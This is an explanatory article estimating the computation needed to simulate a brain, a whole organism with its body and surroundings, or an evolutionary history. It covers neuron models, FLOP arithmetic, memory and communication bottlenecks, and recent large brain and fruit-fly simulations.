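# How much computation it takes to simulate a brain, a whole organism or an evolutionary history

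## What is the difference between simulating a brain, an organism and an evolutionary history?

A brain simulation is a computer model that reproduces some or all of the activity of a nervous system. For decades, people have estimated how much computation this would take. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical study from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) collected more than a dozen estimates of the human brain's computing power or memory, the oldest from 1958. The usual method is to multiply the number of neurons by the number of connections per neuron and the number of operations per connection per second.

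Such estimates cover only the brain, but what its neurons do at any moment depends on signals from the body and, through the body, on the outside world. The brain's wiring also grew from a single cell, whose genome is the product of a very long evolutionary history. If simulating a working brain requires simulating all of this, the estimates are too low, perhaps by many factors of ten.

The philosophical version of the argument starts from the brain in a vat, a brain kept alive in a tank and fed artificial signals. Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, argue that any vat good enough to work would be a surrogate body, and so "no vat at all". Their subject is consciousness, but by the same reasoning, anyone who builds the vat in software has to compute the surrogate body too. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*,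 raises the same objection to estimates of evolution's computation. Working out how neurons fire requires the stimuli that reach them, just as running AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, requires keeping track of the board.

The argument shows that a body and a world add some computation, but not that they add much. In the Go example, the board takes almost no computation compared with the program that plays on it. Misha Yagudin, whom Sempere quotes, gives a sensible scale for judging the added computation. An extra 10% is within the error of the original estimate, a factor of ten makes that estimate a mistake, and a factor of 10^10 is "a disaster".

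### Totals and rates

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, meaning an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP measures an amount of computation and FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) measures its rate, just as kilometres measure distance and kilometres per hour measure speed. Many authors, including Sandberg and Bostrom, write the rate as "FLOPS", which is easily mistaken for the plural of FLOP. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^15 is three orders of magnitude larger than 10^12.

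*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) puts the V100, a data-centre chip that then cost about $10,000, at roughly 10^14 FLOP/s. Leading chips today reach 10^15 FLOP/s or more. A person doing one sum every second, without sleep, would need about 32 million years to do as many as a 10^15 FLOP/s chip does in one second (own arithmetic).

Estimates for brains are usually rates, while estimates for evolution are usually totals, so they can't be compared directly. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so simulating thirty years of a brain's life takes about 10^9 times as many FLOP as simulating one second of it (own arithmetic). Converting a total for evolution into a rate requires choosing how long the rerun should take. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) assume one year in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, a paper on what human evolution implies about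 the difficulty of building machine intelligence.

Neither unit covers memory or how fast data moves around a machine. Carlsmith notes that processors sit idle if a computer cannot store the information it needs or deliver it in time. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a very large brain model in 2005, the machine had too little memory to store the strengths of all the connections, so the program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every step. Estimates in FLOP/s assume that the machine has enough memory and can move data fast enough.

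### Simulation and emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which reproduces a system's outputs, from an emulation, which reproduces the outputs by reproducing their internal causes at a chosen level of detail. Its example is a large language model trained on one person's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation of the diarist's brain would contain the trace of that memory, or would report that there was none. The model cannot recover the trace from the diary, which holds far less information than is needed to determine the state of the diarist's brain.

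This usage comes from Sandberg and Bostrom, who also define it formally. A system has a state x(t), which changes under inputs I by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and it produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with update rule F and output rule G, simulates the first if it starts from a matching state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

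Under a strict definition of simulation, it may be impossible to simulate any brain. Even a network of three neurons can be chaotic, so tiny differences at the start grow until the model and the original behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a weaker standard, under which the model's errors must stay smaller than the brain's own random noise. The model then does something the brain might have done, though not necessarily what it did.

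An emulation isn't necessarily accurate. A model can have the right kind of internal workings and still predict badly, and Zanichelli and colleagues treat accuracy as a separate property that can be measured. Some estimates don't concern emulation at all. Carlsmith asks how much computation is enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does. He notes that the most efficient methods need not resemble the brain's, so a low estimate for matching a brain's abilities and a high estimate for emulating the brain can both be right.

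### Three targets

A simulation of one brain has to represent its neurons, their connections and the changing state of both. Sandberg and Bostrom describe it as a database of parts plus local rules that update each part from moment to moment. They think that if the parts list and rules are right, nobody has to understand why a piece of cortex is organised as it is. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. Many published simulations run for only a few seconds, which is enough to compare the model's activity with a recording, but observing learning takes days or years.

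A simulation of **one organism in its surroundings** adds muscles, a skeleton, sense organs and internal states such as hunger and hormone levels to the brain model, along with a world that changes when the animal acts. When an animal walks, its neurons drive muscles that push against the ground, and sensory signals return to the neurons. A model of the neurons covers only part of this loop. The simulation may cover one episode of behaviour or a whole life.

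Researchers disagree about how much of the body a simulation of an organism must include. Sandberg and Bostrom assume "brain-centredness", meaning that accurate behaviour requires simulating only the brain and some parts of the body. They also distinguish an adequate body or environment, which supplies enough of the right signals for the brain to function, from a convincing one, which the simulated creature could hardly tell from the real thing. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still list whether an emulation must include the whole body as an open question. An organism model can also mean a far more ambitious simulation of every cell in the body, which has little in common with a simulated brain attached to a mechanical body.

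A simulation of an evolutionary history needs a population of creatures, genomes that they pass on with variations, and a fitness function, which is the rule or test that decides which variants reproduce. Shulman and Bostrom observe that the test typically takes the most computation. To test a creature for intelligence, the program plausibly has to simulate its brain as it develops, learns and thinks, so the organism simulation has to be repeated for every creature. The simulation covers the time that nervous systems have existed, which is something under a billion years, or longer if it starts before the first neuron.

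In rough bookkeeping (own notation, with every rate in FLOP per simulated second), the totals are:

- one brain: brain rate × duration
- one organism: (brain rate + body rate + world rate) × duration
- an evolutionary history: (number of creatures alive × (brain rate + body rate) + world rate) × duration

The creatures share a world, so the last line counts the computation for the world only once, although a world for a whole population has to be much larger than a world for one animal. Shulman and Bostrom count only nervous systems in their figure for evolution, which leaves the body and world terms at zero. Ajeya Cotra does the same in the evolution anchor, an estimate of the computation done by all animal nervous systems since neurons first evolved.

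### Copying, growing and searching

Which of these costs anyone has to pay depends on what they start with.

Researchers can simulate a finished animal by scanning its tissue, turning the images into a model and running the model. They don't have to simulate development or evolution, because the results of both are already in the tissue. Similarly, anyone with a copy of a trained neural network can run it without repeating the training. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times more.

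A simulation that starts from a genome has to simulate the animal's development, because the genome does not record the brain's finished wiring. In *Constructive connectomics*, the neuroscientists Kerstjens, Michel and Douglas (2022) estimate that a genome sequence holds less than 1 gigabyte, at two bits per base pair, while a plain table of which neuron connects to which in a mouse brain would take at least 10 terabytes, about ten thousand times as much. The genome is too small to contain the table, so the dividing cells must produce the wiring by a procedure that takes less information to specify.

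In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) compare the genome to the narrow middle layer of an autoencoder, a neural network that can compress images of horses into a few numbers and then expand those numbers into an image of a new horse. In this comparison, evolution compresses the information and development expands it into an organism. Mitchell and Cheney reject the familiar picture of the genome as a blueprint in which each part matches a part of the organism. In their view, the genome holds no direct description of the adult, and no stretch of DNA stands for a particular piece of the brain's wiring.

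A simulation that starts from a genome therefore has to run the process of growth. The neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger, quoted in TechTalks' *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain* (2021), describes growth as a feedback loop. Active parts of the genome make products that change which parts become active next, and a given step "may not have been possible before and may not be possible ever again". The simulation would also need the working cell machinery and the particular packaging of DNA that a fertilised egg inherits.

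Mitchell and Cheney discuss another metaphor, the recipe, which shows why a simulation might need so much computation. A recipe can be short because it does not have to explain the chemistry of baking, which the oven and the ingredients provide. A computer has no oven, so the programmer has to supply as much of the chemistry as the result depends on.

Simulating development may not require simulating every detail of it. Kerstjens and colleagues simulated growing nerve fibres with no molecular detail. They assumed that daughter cells resemble their parent in gene expression and stay close to each other, which gives the brain something like an address system based on cell descent. When they used gene expression measured in mouse brains, the simulated fibres found distant targets and formed what they call a "qualitatively plausible connectome" (a map of which neurons connect to which). Plausible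 wiring is far from a working mouse, but the result suggests that some of development can be simulated with little computation.

Someone with neither an animal nor a genome to work from has to search for a design, either by simulating evolution or by a substitute that could take much less computation. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of natural selection concerned matters other than intelligence, such as the arms race between parasites and immune systems, and that evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. An engineer who wanted only intelligence could skip most of this. They don't estimate how much computation that would save, and write that it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

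Simulating a copy of an existing brain doesn't require simulating its history, and simulating an animal grown from a known genome requires simulating its development but not its evolution. Only a design that nobody can copy from nature also requires the computation for a successful search, which need not be the one that took place on Earth.

### Levels of detail

The same brain can be a few hundred interacting modules or a cloud of atoms, depending on who is modelling it. Sandberg and Bostrom set out eleven levels, with the coarsest first:

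| Level | What the model keeps track of |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Functional modules; brain regions and the links between them |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons |
| 4 | Firing of individual neurons and the state of their connections |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages within parts of each neuron |
| 6–7 | Concentrations of small molecules; then of proteins, with gene activity |
| 8–9 | States of protein complexes; then their positions inside the cell |
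| 10 | Individual molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* estimates the computation rate by multiplying the number of elements in the model, the operations each needs per time step, and the number of steps per second. At level 3, 10^13 connections with one operation each and 100 steps a second give 10^15 FLOP/s for a human brain. At level 10, 10^25 molecules with 1,000 operations each and 10^15 steps a second give 10^43 FLOP/s. These estimates for the same organ differ by 28 orders of magnitude, so a figure for "simulating a brain" is ambiguous unless it specifies the level.

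Moving up the table means coarse-graining, or replacing many small parts with fewer, larger ones. This takes less computation but requires the modeller to know what the small parts do collectively. It works only if the system has scale separation, meaning that large, slow events are insensitive to the details of small, fast ones. Computers have scale separation, so a program that imitates an old machine can work with bits and ignore the currents in the circuits. Turbulent fluids lack it, and Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains lack it too.

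When the two polled the experts at their 2007 workshop, most answers fell between levels 4 and 6, though two participants thought levels 8 or 9 might be necessary at first. The poll was informal and the participants were already interested in the project, so it is weak evidence of which level is needed. Zanichelli and colleagues still leave open whether a faithful emulation can stop at neurons or must model molecules, and regard this as a question for experiment.

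Simulating bodies, worlds and evolutionary histories also requires choosing a level of detail, which can vary within a simulation. For example, a detailed brain can sit in a crude body. For evolution, Sempere asks for the least detailed world in which selection could still produce intelligent life, and suggests possible answers ranging from the video game *Minecraft* to a planet with a full atmosphere. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that simulating a world accurately down to its microphysics would require an infeasible amount of computation. They expect that an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would evolve intelligence more efficiently than a close copy of nature.

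## How much computation does a single brain take?

Most simulations of whole brains work at levels 4 and 5 of the table above, which represent individual neurons. The program uses computation to update the neurons and to pass signals across synapses, the junctions between them. The total computation depends as much on how often the program does each of these as on how many neurons and synapses there are.

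### How a program simulates a neuron

A neuron has a voltage across its outer membrane. Signals from other neurons push the voltage up or down, and when it crosses a threshold the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels to the neurons downstream. The leaky integrate-and-fire model reduces this to one state variable (a number that the program carries over from one moment to the next). That variable is the voltage u, counted from its resting level. The program cuts time into steps, often of 0.1 milliseconds, and at every step it does the following for each neuron:

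1. It adds up the spikes arriving now, each weighted by the strength of its synapse, to get the input current I.
2. It updates the voltage with the rule u ← a·u + b·I. The constant a is slightly less than 1, so old charge leaks away, and b converts current into voltage.
3. It compares u with the threshold. If u is higher, the neuron fires and u drops back to its resting level.
4. It schedules any spike to reach each downstream neuron after a delay.

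If the membrane loses its charge over about 20 milliseconds, a is about 0.995 for a 0.1-millisecond step. Items 2 and 3 need two multiplications, an addition and a comparison, or 4 operations if the comparison counts as one. The model therefore takes 4 FLOP per simulated millisecond with 1-millisecond steps and 40 with 0.1-millisecond steps (own arithmetic). Zanichelli and colleagues give the same range. Because it needs so little computation, the model is the usual choice for very large networks. It leaves out the ion channels that produce the spike, the neuron's shape, and firing patterns such as bursts.

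The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which two physiologists derived in 1952 from experiments on the giant nerve fibre of the squid, puts the ion channels back:

C·dV/dt = I − g_Na·m³h·(V − E_Na) − g_K·n⁴·(V − E_K) − g_L·(V − E_L)

Here V is the voltage and C is the membrane's capacity to hold charge. The last three terms are the sodium, potassium and leak currents. Each g is a maximum conductance, and each E is the voltage at which that current stops. The variables m, h and n run from 0 to 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. Each has its own equation, with rates that depend on exponential functions of V, which take many operations to compute. With four state variables instead of one, the model needs from a few hundred to well over a thousand FLOP per millisecond. It reproduces the real shape of a spike, but in its basic form it still treats the whole neuron as a single point.

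Real neurons branch, and a signal on a distant branch may fade or trigger a local spike before it reaches the cell body. A multi-compartment model divides the neuron into segments, each with its own voltage and channels, and current flows between neighbouring segments in proportion to their difference in voltage. The amount of computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of segments. Some models have thousands, although two to five may be enough for many purposes. Even these models usually leave out gene activity, most of the cell's chemistry and the glia, which are the brain's non-neuronal cells.

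Simulating the atoms of a neuron is currently infeasible. Molecular dynamics, which simulates the atoms of single ion channels, covers a few microseconds at best, while a channel may take milliseconds to open. Zanichelli and colleagues expect it to help only by supplying numbers for the coarser models.

Estimates of how much computation each neuron model needs are unsettled, because they depend on the time step. Izhikevich (2004), in *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?*, compared the popular models and favoured one of his own, which has two state variables and can imitate many firing patterns. A blog post, *Simple Model of Spiking Neurons*, gives his counts as 5 FLOP for integrate-and-fire, 13 for his own model and 1,200 for Hodgkin-Huxley. Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero (2020), in *On the accuracy and computational cost of spiking neuron implementation*, report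 two widely accepted beliefs in the field: that Hodgkin-Huxley needs a prohibitive amount of computation, and that Izhikevich's model is about as efficient as integrate-and-fire. Skocik and Long, in *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, worked out how small the time steps must be for accurate solutions. With those steps, integrate-and-fire still needed the least computation, but Izhikevich's model and Hodgkin-Huxley needed about the same amount as each other.

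Synapse models also vary in detail. In the simplest, a synapse is a fixed weight, and each spike makes the receiving neuron's current jump. A more detailed model lets the response rise and fade. The Tsodyks-Markram model gives each synapse a store of resources that runs down with use and recovers over the next few seconds. Simulating learning requires another rule, such as one that strengthens a synapse when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one. A human neuron has a thousand or more synapses, so adding a state variable per synapse increases the total computation far more than adding one per neuron.

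### Four brains at two levels of detail

We calculated all the rates in the table by multiplying the number of neurons by the computation needed to simulate one neuron in real time. We assumed 40 FLOP per millisecond for an integrate-and-fire neuron and, for the detailed model, five Hodgkin-Huxley compartments at 1,200 FLOP per millisecond each. The rates cover neurons only.

| Animal | Neurons | Integrate-and-fire (FLOP/s) | Five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley (FLOP/s) |
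|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | 10^7 | 2 × 10^9 |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 6 × 10^9 | 8 × 10^11 |
| Mouse | 70 million | 3 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^14 |
| Human | 86 billion | 3 × 10^15 | 5 × 10^17 |

A leading chip, at 10^15 FLOP/s, could in principle simulate a mouse's neurons at either level of detail. A human brain's neurons would take a few such chips at the simpler level and several hundred at the more detailed one. No simulation comes close to this in practice, partly because simulations must also compute the synapses, which the table leaves out.

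How a program treats synapses can change the total by a factor of thousands. The largest human-scale run so far had 10^14 synapses. A time-based program updates every synapse at every step, so with 10,000 steps per second and one operation per update, it would need 10^18 FLOP/s, about 300 times the integrate-and-fire figure for all the neurons. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. If the average neuron fires once a second, synapses receive 10^14 spikes per second in total, which takes 10^14 FLOP/s at one operation per spike (own arithmetic).

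The ratio between the two methods' estimates is steps per second divided by spikes per second. It is 10,000 in this example and would be 1,000 if neurons fired ten times a second. Realistic synapses need more than one operation, which raises both estimates.

Zanichelli and colleagues also find that event-driven synapses save several orders of magnitude in computation. But Hodgkin-Huxley neurons change continuously, so the program still has to update them at every step, which takes the 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s in the table. In a dense network with a lot of firing, keeping track of the events may take as much computation as it saves. A common compromise is to update neurons at every step and synapses only when spikes arrive.

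### The estimates of 2008 and 2020

The two best-known estimates for the human brain differ partly because one is based on time steps and the other on spikes. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, which uses time steps, estimates 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons and 10^22 FLOP/s for a more detailed model (level 5) that includes ion channels and compartments within each neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues give the roadmap's full range as 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail, and consider the requirement "radically uncertain".

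Carlsmith (2020) wrote his estimate for Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted to forecast when AI systems would be able to do what people do, so it concerns matching the brain's abilities and not emulation. He consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods:

- The mechanistic method counts what the brain's parts do. He put the traffic at 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses per second and allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.
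- The functional method takes a piece of the brain, such as the retina, and asks how much computation an artificial system needs to do the same job.
- The limit method starts from physics. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and erasing a bit of information at body temperature takes a known minimum of energy. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can't be doing much more than 10^21 FLOP/s.
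- The communication method starts from how fast the brain can move information around, and he developed it least.

Joe Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, given the right software. He gave less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

In the arithmetic above, updating 10^14 synapses at every time step gives 10^18, Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for spiking networks. Counting only spikes as they arrive gives 10^15, which is inside Carlsmith's mechanistic range. The thousandfold gap is therefore mostly a difference in how operations are counted. The gap between either figure and 10^22 reflects a real disagreement about whether the insides of neurons matter.

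### Why memory and links matter more than arithmetic

Passing one spike across one synapse takes an addition or two, but the program must first fetch the synapse's strength, delay and target from memory. The targets are scattered across memory, so the processor spends most of its time waiting. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest human-scale run to date, which sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The part of the machine that the simulation used has a peak of about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so it ran at roughly 1% of that peak (own arithmetic).

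A simulation also needs memory to store the synapses. At 12 bytes each (four for the target, four for the strength and four for the delay), 10^14 synapses take up 1.2 petabytes, the memory of about 19,000 graphics processors (GPUs) with 64 gigabytes each (own arithmetic). Schons similarly estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that simulating the simplest possible neurons would take about 20 GPUs for a mouse brain and 20,000 for a human one, and that the GPUs would still spend most of their time moving data. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre in Seattle, likewise expects a human emulation to need something like an entire data centre.

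When the network is spread over thousands of chips, spikes also have to travel between them. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, call this traffic the main bottleneck for large networks of simple neurons. The messages that carry spikes are very small. They averaged 357 bytes in the LineShine run, while network links typically approach full speed only with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. Messages of that size would use about 4% of a link's capacity if they were sent one by one.

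Feng and colleagues avoided this by bundling messages that were going the same way. They also used the brain's own delays. A spike due in 76 steps, about the average delay in their model, can cross the network while the processors work on something else. Together these measures made the program between 59% and 262% faster than with standard communication routines.

To save memory, they used Izhikevich's 2005 method of regenerating synapses from a random seed whenever a spike has to pass through them. In a test on a small part of the model, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the original. Regeneration works only if the synapses are random and never change, so it can't be used for a measured connectome or a brain that learns.

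Hardware trends have made this worse. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, every two years peak arithmetic speed has tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and the bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, these rates compound to factors of about 59,000, 110 and 29 (own arithmetic). Memory capacity has also lagged. El Capitan, an American supercomputer that came into service in 2024, has about 42,000 times the processing power of Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 but only 540 times the memory.

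One response is to use specialised chips. Neuromorphic computers imitate the brain by computing a synapse's activity only when a spike arrives. Hala Point, at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion artificial synapses. That is more neurons than a mouse has, but only about 110 synapses per neuron (own arithmetic).

A machine with the right peak speed and ordinary memory might therefore run a brain simulation a hundred times too slowly.

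### The largest runs so far

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Hardware | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain, Fudan University, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Spiking, simplified | 14,012 GPUs | 120 times slower than real time |
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments | 145,728 nodes | 32 times slower |
| Macaque visual areas, 2025 | 4.1 million | 24 billion | Single-point | 32 GPUs | About 15 times slower |
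| Human brain, LineShine, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Integrate-and-fire | 18,432 nodes | Not reported |
| Fly nervous system, 2026 | 166,700 | 25.6 million connections | Integrate-and-fire | One gaming graphics card | 1.46 times faster |

The mouse run has by far the most detailed neurons. Teams from the Allen Institute and Japan's University of Electro-Communications simulated the whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The model covers 86 connected brain regions, according to the university's *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). Anton Arkhipov, who led the American side, told GeekWire that very detailed simulations often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller than this one.

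Each neuron has hundreds of compartments, but the neurons are still simplified. Neulite, the project behind the simulation software, describes them as "perisomatic", which normally means that only the area around the cell body has active ion channels and the branches conduct passively. Arkhipov also noted that the synapses don't change with experience, that there are no neuromodulators (chemicals that alter how whole groups of neurons respond), and that the sensory input is crude. The cortex holds only about one in seven of a mouse's neurons.

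We can use this run to check the older estimates. Feng and colleagues quote its speed as an estimated 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. At 32 seconds of machine time per simulated second, that is about 2 × 10^17 FLOP for each second of mouse cortex, or 2.6 × 10^10 per neuron. With the same computation per neuron, 86 billion neurons would need 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s (own arithmetic), within a factor of ten of Sandberg and Bostrom's 10^22 for level 5. The scaled figure is probably too high, because most human neurons are outside the cortex and many of those are tiny, with few branches. Even so, it is about 4,000 times the five-compartment figure in the species table, which gives some idea of how steeply computation rises with detail.

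Arkhipov thinks a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku. But he also told GeekWire that a model that runs at this scale can still be incomplete or wrong.

Human-scale simulations make the opposite trade-off. The Fudan team simulated about five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of real-time speed, which means about ten hours of computing (own calculation). Schons reports that the team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, and that each simulated neuron had about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number.

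The LineShine model roughly doubles the synapses. Its wiring also comes from MRI, which shows how strongly small blocks of tissue connect but not which neuron connects to which. Within those limits, the program draws the individual connections, their strengths and their delays at random. The strengths stay fixed because Feng and colleagues judged that there was too little evidence to set learning rules for a whole brain. They report that the main phase took about 2,900 seconds to compute, but not how much brain time it simulated, so readers can't compare its speed with real time. The run is an impressive feat of engineering, but the model is closer to a random network with human proportions than to a human brain.

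The largest simulation by Golosio and colleagues had 230 million neurons, more than three times as many as a mouse, and 2.6 trillion synapses. It ran on 1,024 GPUs, and its wiring was purely random. Based on memory use, they project that JUPITER, a European supercomputer, could hold 20 billion neurons and 10^14 synapses, about the scale of the human cortex, but they have not run a simulation that large. Their macaque model has more realistic wiring but far fewer neurons. Memory limited it too, because each of its 32 GPUs had room for only one visual area.

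### A fly on one graphics card

The hobby project *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) simulates the entire nervous system of a male fruit fly on an RTX 3070 Ti, a gaming graphics card. The wiring comes from a connectome that the Janelia research campus and Google released in 2026. It covers the nerve cord (the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord) as well as the brain, so it has 166,700 neurons instead of the usual 140,000. The program runs in batches of 200 steps, which cover 20 milliseconds of fly time at 0.1 milliseconds per step. The card finishes a batch in about 14 milliseconds, while an ordinary processor needs about 85.

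Part of the explanation is that the fly has half a million times fewer neurons than a person. Its 25.6 million connections, at 12 bytes each, also take up only about 300 megabytes (own arithmetic). They fit easily in the memory of one card, so no spike has to cross a network, which was the bottleneck that the LineShine team spent most of its effort on.

The model uses the same simple neurons as the human-scale runs, and some cells that signal without spikes in a real fly send no signals in the model. Unlike the human-scale models, though, it uses wiring that researchers traced in a real animal, and it runs fast enough to take in live webcam video and control the legs of a small walking robot.

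## What do a body and its surroundings add to a simulated brain?

A simulated brain on its own turns incoming spikes into outgoing spikes. In an animal, the outgoing spikes move the body, and every movement changes what the animal senses next. When a walking fly turns, for example, the smell at each antenna changes and the scene shifts across its eyes. The path from the world through the senses, neurons and muscles and back to the world is called the sensorimotor loop.

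In Sandberg and Bostrom's notation, a brain model takes inputs I(t) and produces outputs O(t). For a brain without a body, someone has to write down the inputs in advance. A body and a world add two rules (own notation, with w for the state of both together):

- w(t+1) = p(w(t), O(t)), where p is the physics
- I(t) = h(w(t)), where h describes the sense organs

The inputs now depend on everything the brain has done so far. A recording of what a real animal sensed can't replace them, because it becomes wrong as soon as the model moves differently from the animal.

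*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much the signals returning from the senses matter. Its model, a simulated fly nervous system joined to a body, walks around walls to find sources of an odour. The team recorded the model's leg commands, turned the fly's starting direction by 30 degrees and replayed the commands with the senses off. The replays reached 2% of the sources on average. With its senses on, the model reached 94% from the same rotated start.

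Many of these loops don't pass through the brain. In *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, Bates and colleagues (2026) mapped the brain and nerve cord of one female fly and found that sensory cells in a body part are the main influence on that part's motor neurons. A model of the brain alone leaves out most of this local circuitry.

Researchers can test a brain model that has no body by checking whether the right neurons fire. For a reflex that depends on one muscle, this comes close to testing behaviour. But they can't test whether such a model would find food, keep its balance or walk around a wall, because these depend on what happens after each movement.

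### What a body model contains

The fly models in this section use MuJoCo, a physics engine that calculates how solid objects move when forces act on them. At each time step, typically 0.1 milliseconds, it adds up the forces from gravity, the joints and any contacts, calculates how each body part accelerates, and moves the part slightly. Two research groups have built detailed fly bodies this way. The Janelia research campus and Google DeepMind built one together, described in *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion* (Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues, 2025). A group at EPFL, a Swiss university, built the other, described in *NeuroMechFly v2, simulating embodied sensorimotor control in adult Drosophila* (Wang-Chen, Stimpfling and colleagues, 2024).

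**Skeleton and joints.** Vaxenburg and colleagues took a female fly apart, imaged the pieces under a microscope and built a model with 67 rigid parts and joints that allow 102 independent movements. They also weighed the heads, legs, wings and other parts of 52 flies in bulk. The complete model weighs just under a milligram.

The model has no muscles. Instead, motors at the joints apply a twisting force or push the joint towards a target angle. Vaxenburg and colleagues warn against treating the signals sent to these motors as biologically meaningful, because muscles don't work that way. They consider the resulting forces more meaningful.

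The engine has to detect contacts, such as a foot touching the floor or another leg. Flies also have sticky feet. Wang-Chen and colleagues couldn't easily model the real physics of adhesion, so they added a force that holds each foot to the surface until the leg lifts. This force let the model sometimes walk on slopes steeper than 90 degrees, where it was partly upside down, whereas without it the model slipped on slopes as gentle as 30 degrees.

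Simulating airflow around a beating wing takes a lot of computation, so the Janelia model instead uses a formula for the forces on a thin ellipsoid. The team adjusted the formula's coefficients until the model hovered steadily. Flight remained stable when they changed the coefficients by 20%, so the exact values don't seem to matter much.

**Senses.** NeuroMechFly has a camera at each eye and reduces each image to 721 points, close to the number of facets in a real fly's eye. It also has odour sensors on the antennae and mouthparts, and can report joint angles and ground contacts.

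Both simulated fly bodies can walk without a model of a fly's brain. The Janelia team trained artificial neural networks to copy the movements of filmed flies, while the EPFL team combined recorded steps with simple oscillators and rules for freeing a stuck leg. If someone later attaches a brain model to one of these bodies, realistic walking is therefore only weak evidence that the model is accurate.

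A body creates problems that a brain model would not have on its own. Wang-Chen and colleagues connected their simulated fly to a connectome-based model of the visual system and had it follow another simulated fly. It could do this on flat ground, but on rough ground its head rocked with each step, and it followed reliably only when it used signals from its legs to keep its head steady.

### How much computation the body takes

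Vaxenburg and colleagues published running times for one core of an Intel server processor. *Fly Rig Anatomy*, the hobby project described in the previous section, gives times for a fly's whole nervous system made of integrate-and-fire neurons. Converted to the time needed for one simulated second (own arithmetic), they are:

| What the program simulates | Hardware | Time per simulated second |
|---|---|---|
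| Walking body, physics only | One processor core | 2.3 seconds |
| Walking body with its trained controller | One processor core | 6.9 seconds |
| Flying body, physics only | One processor core | 5.6 seconds |
| Flying body with its trained controller | One processor core | 42 seconds |
| Nervous system, 166,700 neurons | Ordinary processor | 4.3 seconds |
| Nervous system, 166,700 neurons | Gaming graphics card | 0.7 seconds |

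Simulating the physics of a walking fly takes about half as long as running the simplest model of its nervous system, though the comparison is rough because the programs ran on different processors. One core of that Intel processor can do at most about 4 × 10^10 FLOP per second, so the physics takes at most about 10^11 FLOP per simulated second of walking (own arithmetic). This upper limit lies between the earlier estimates for a fly's neurons, which were 6 × 10^9 FLOP/s for integrate-and-fire neurons and 8 × 10^11 FLOP/s for more detailed ones. A fly's body and brain therefore take broadly similar amounts of computation to simulate.

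For larger animals, the brain should account for most of the computation. A physics engine's work grows with the number of joints and contacts. A person has several hundred thousand times as many neurons as a fly, but the ratio of joints is far smaller. If simulating a human body took 100 times the fly's limit, or 10^13 FLOP/s, that would be about 0.3% of the 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s estimated for a human brain's neurons at the simplest level (own arithmetic).

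These figures are low because the simulations use rigid parts, simple shapes and a formula in place of moving air. Simulating soft tissue or turbulent air could take far more computation than simulating the brain. The surroundings are also minimal. In the experiment by Minnick and colleagues, they consist of a floor, some boxes for walls, and an odour whose strength falls with the square of the distance. A later section covers the separate problem of simulating a world for a whole evolving population.

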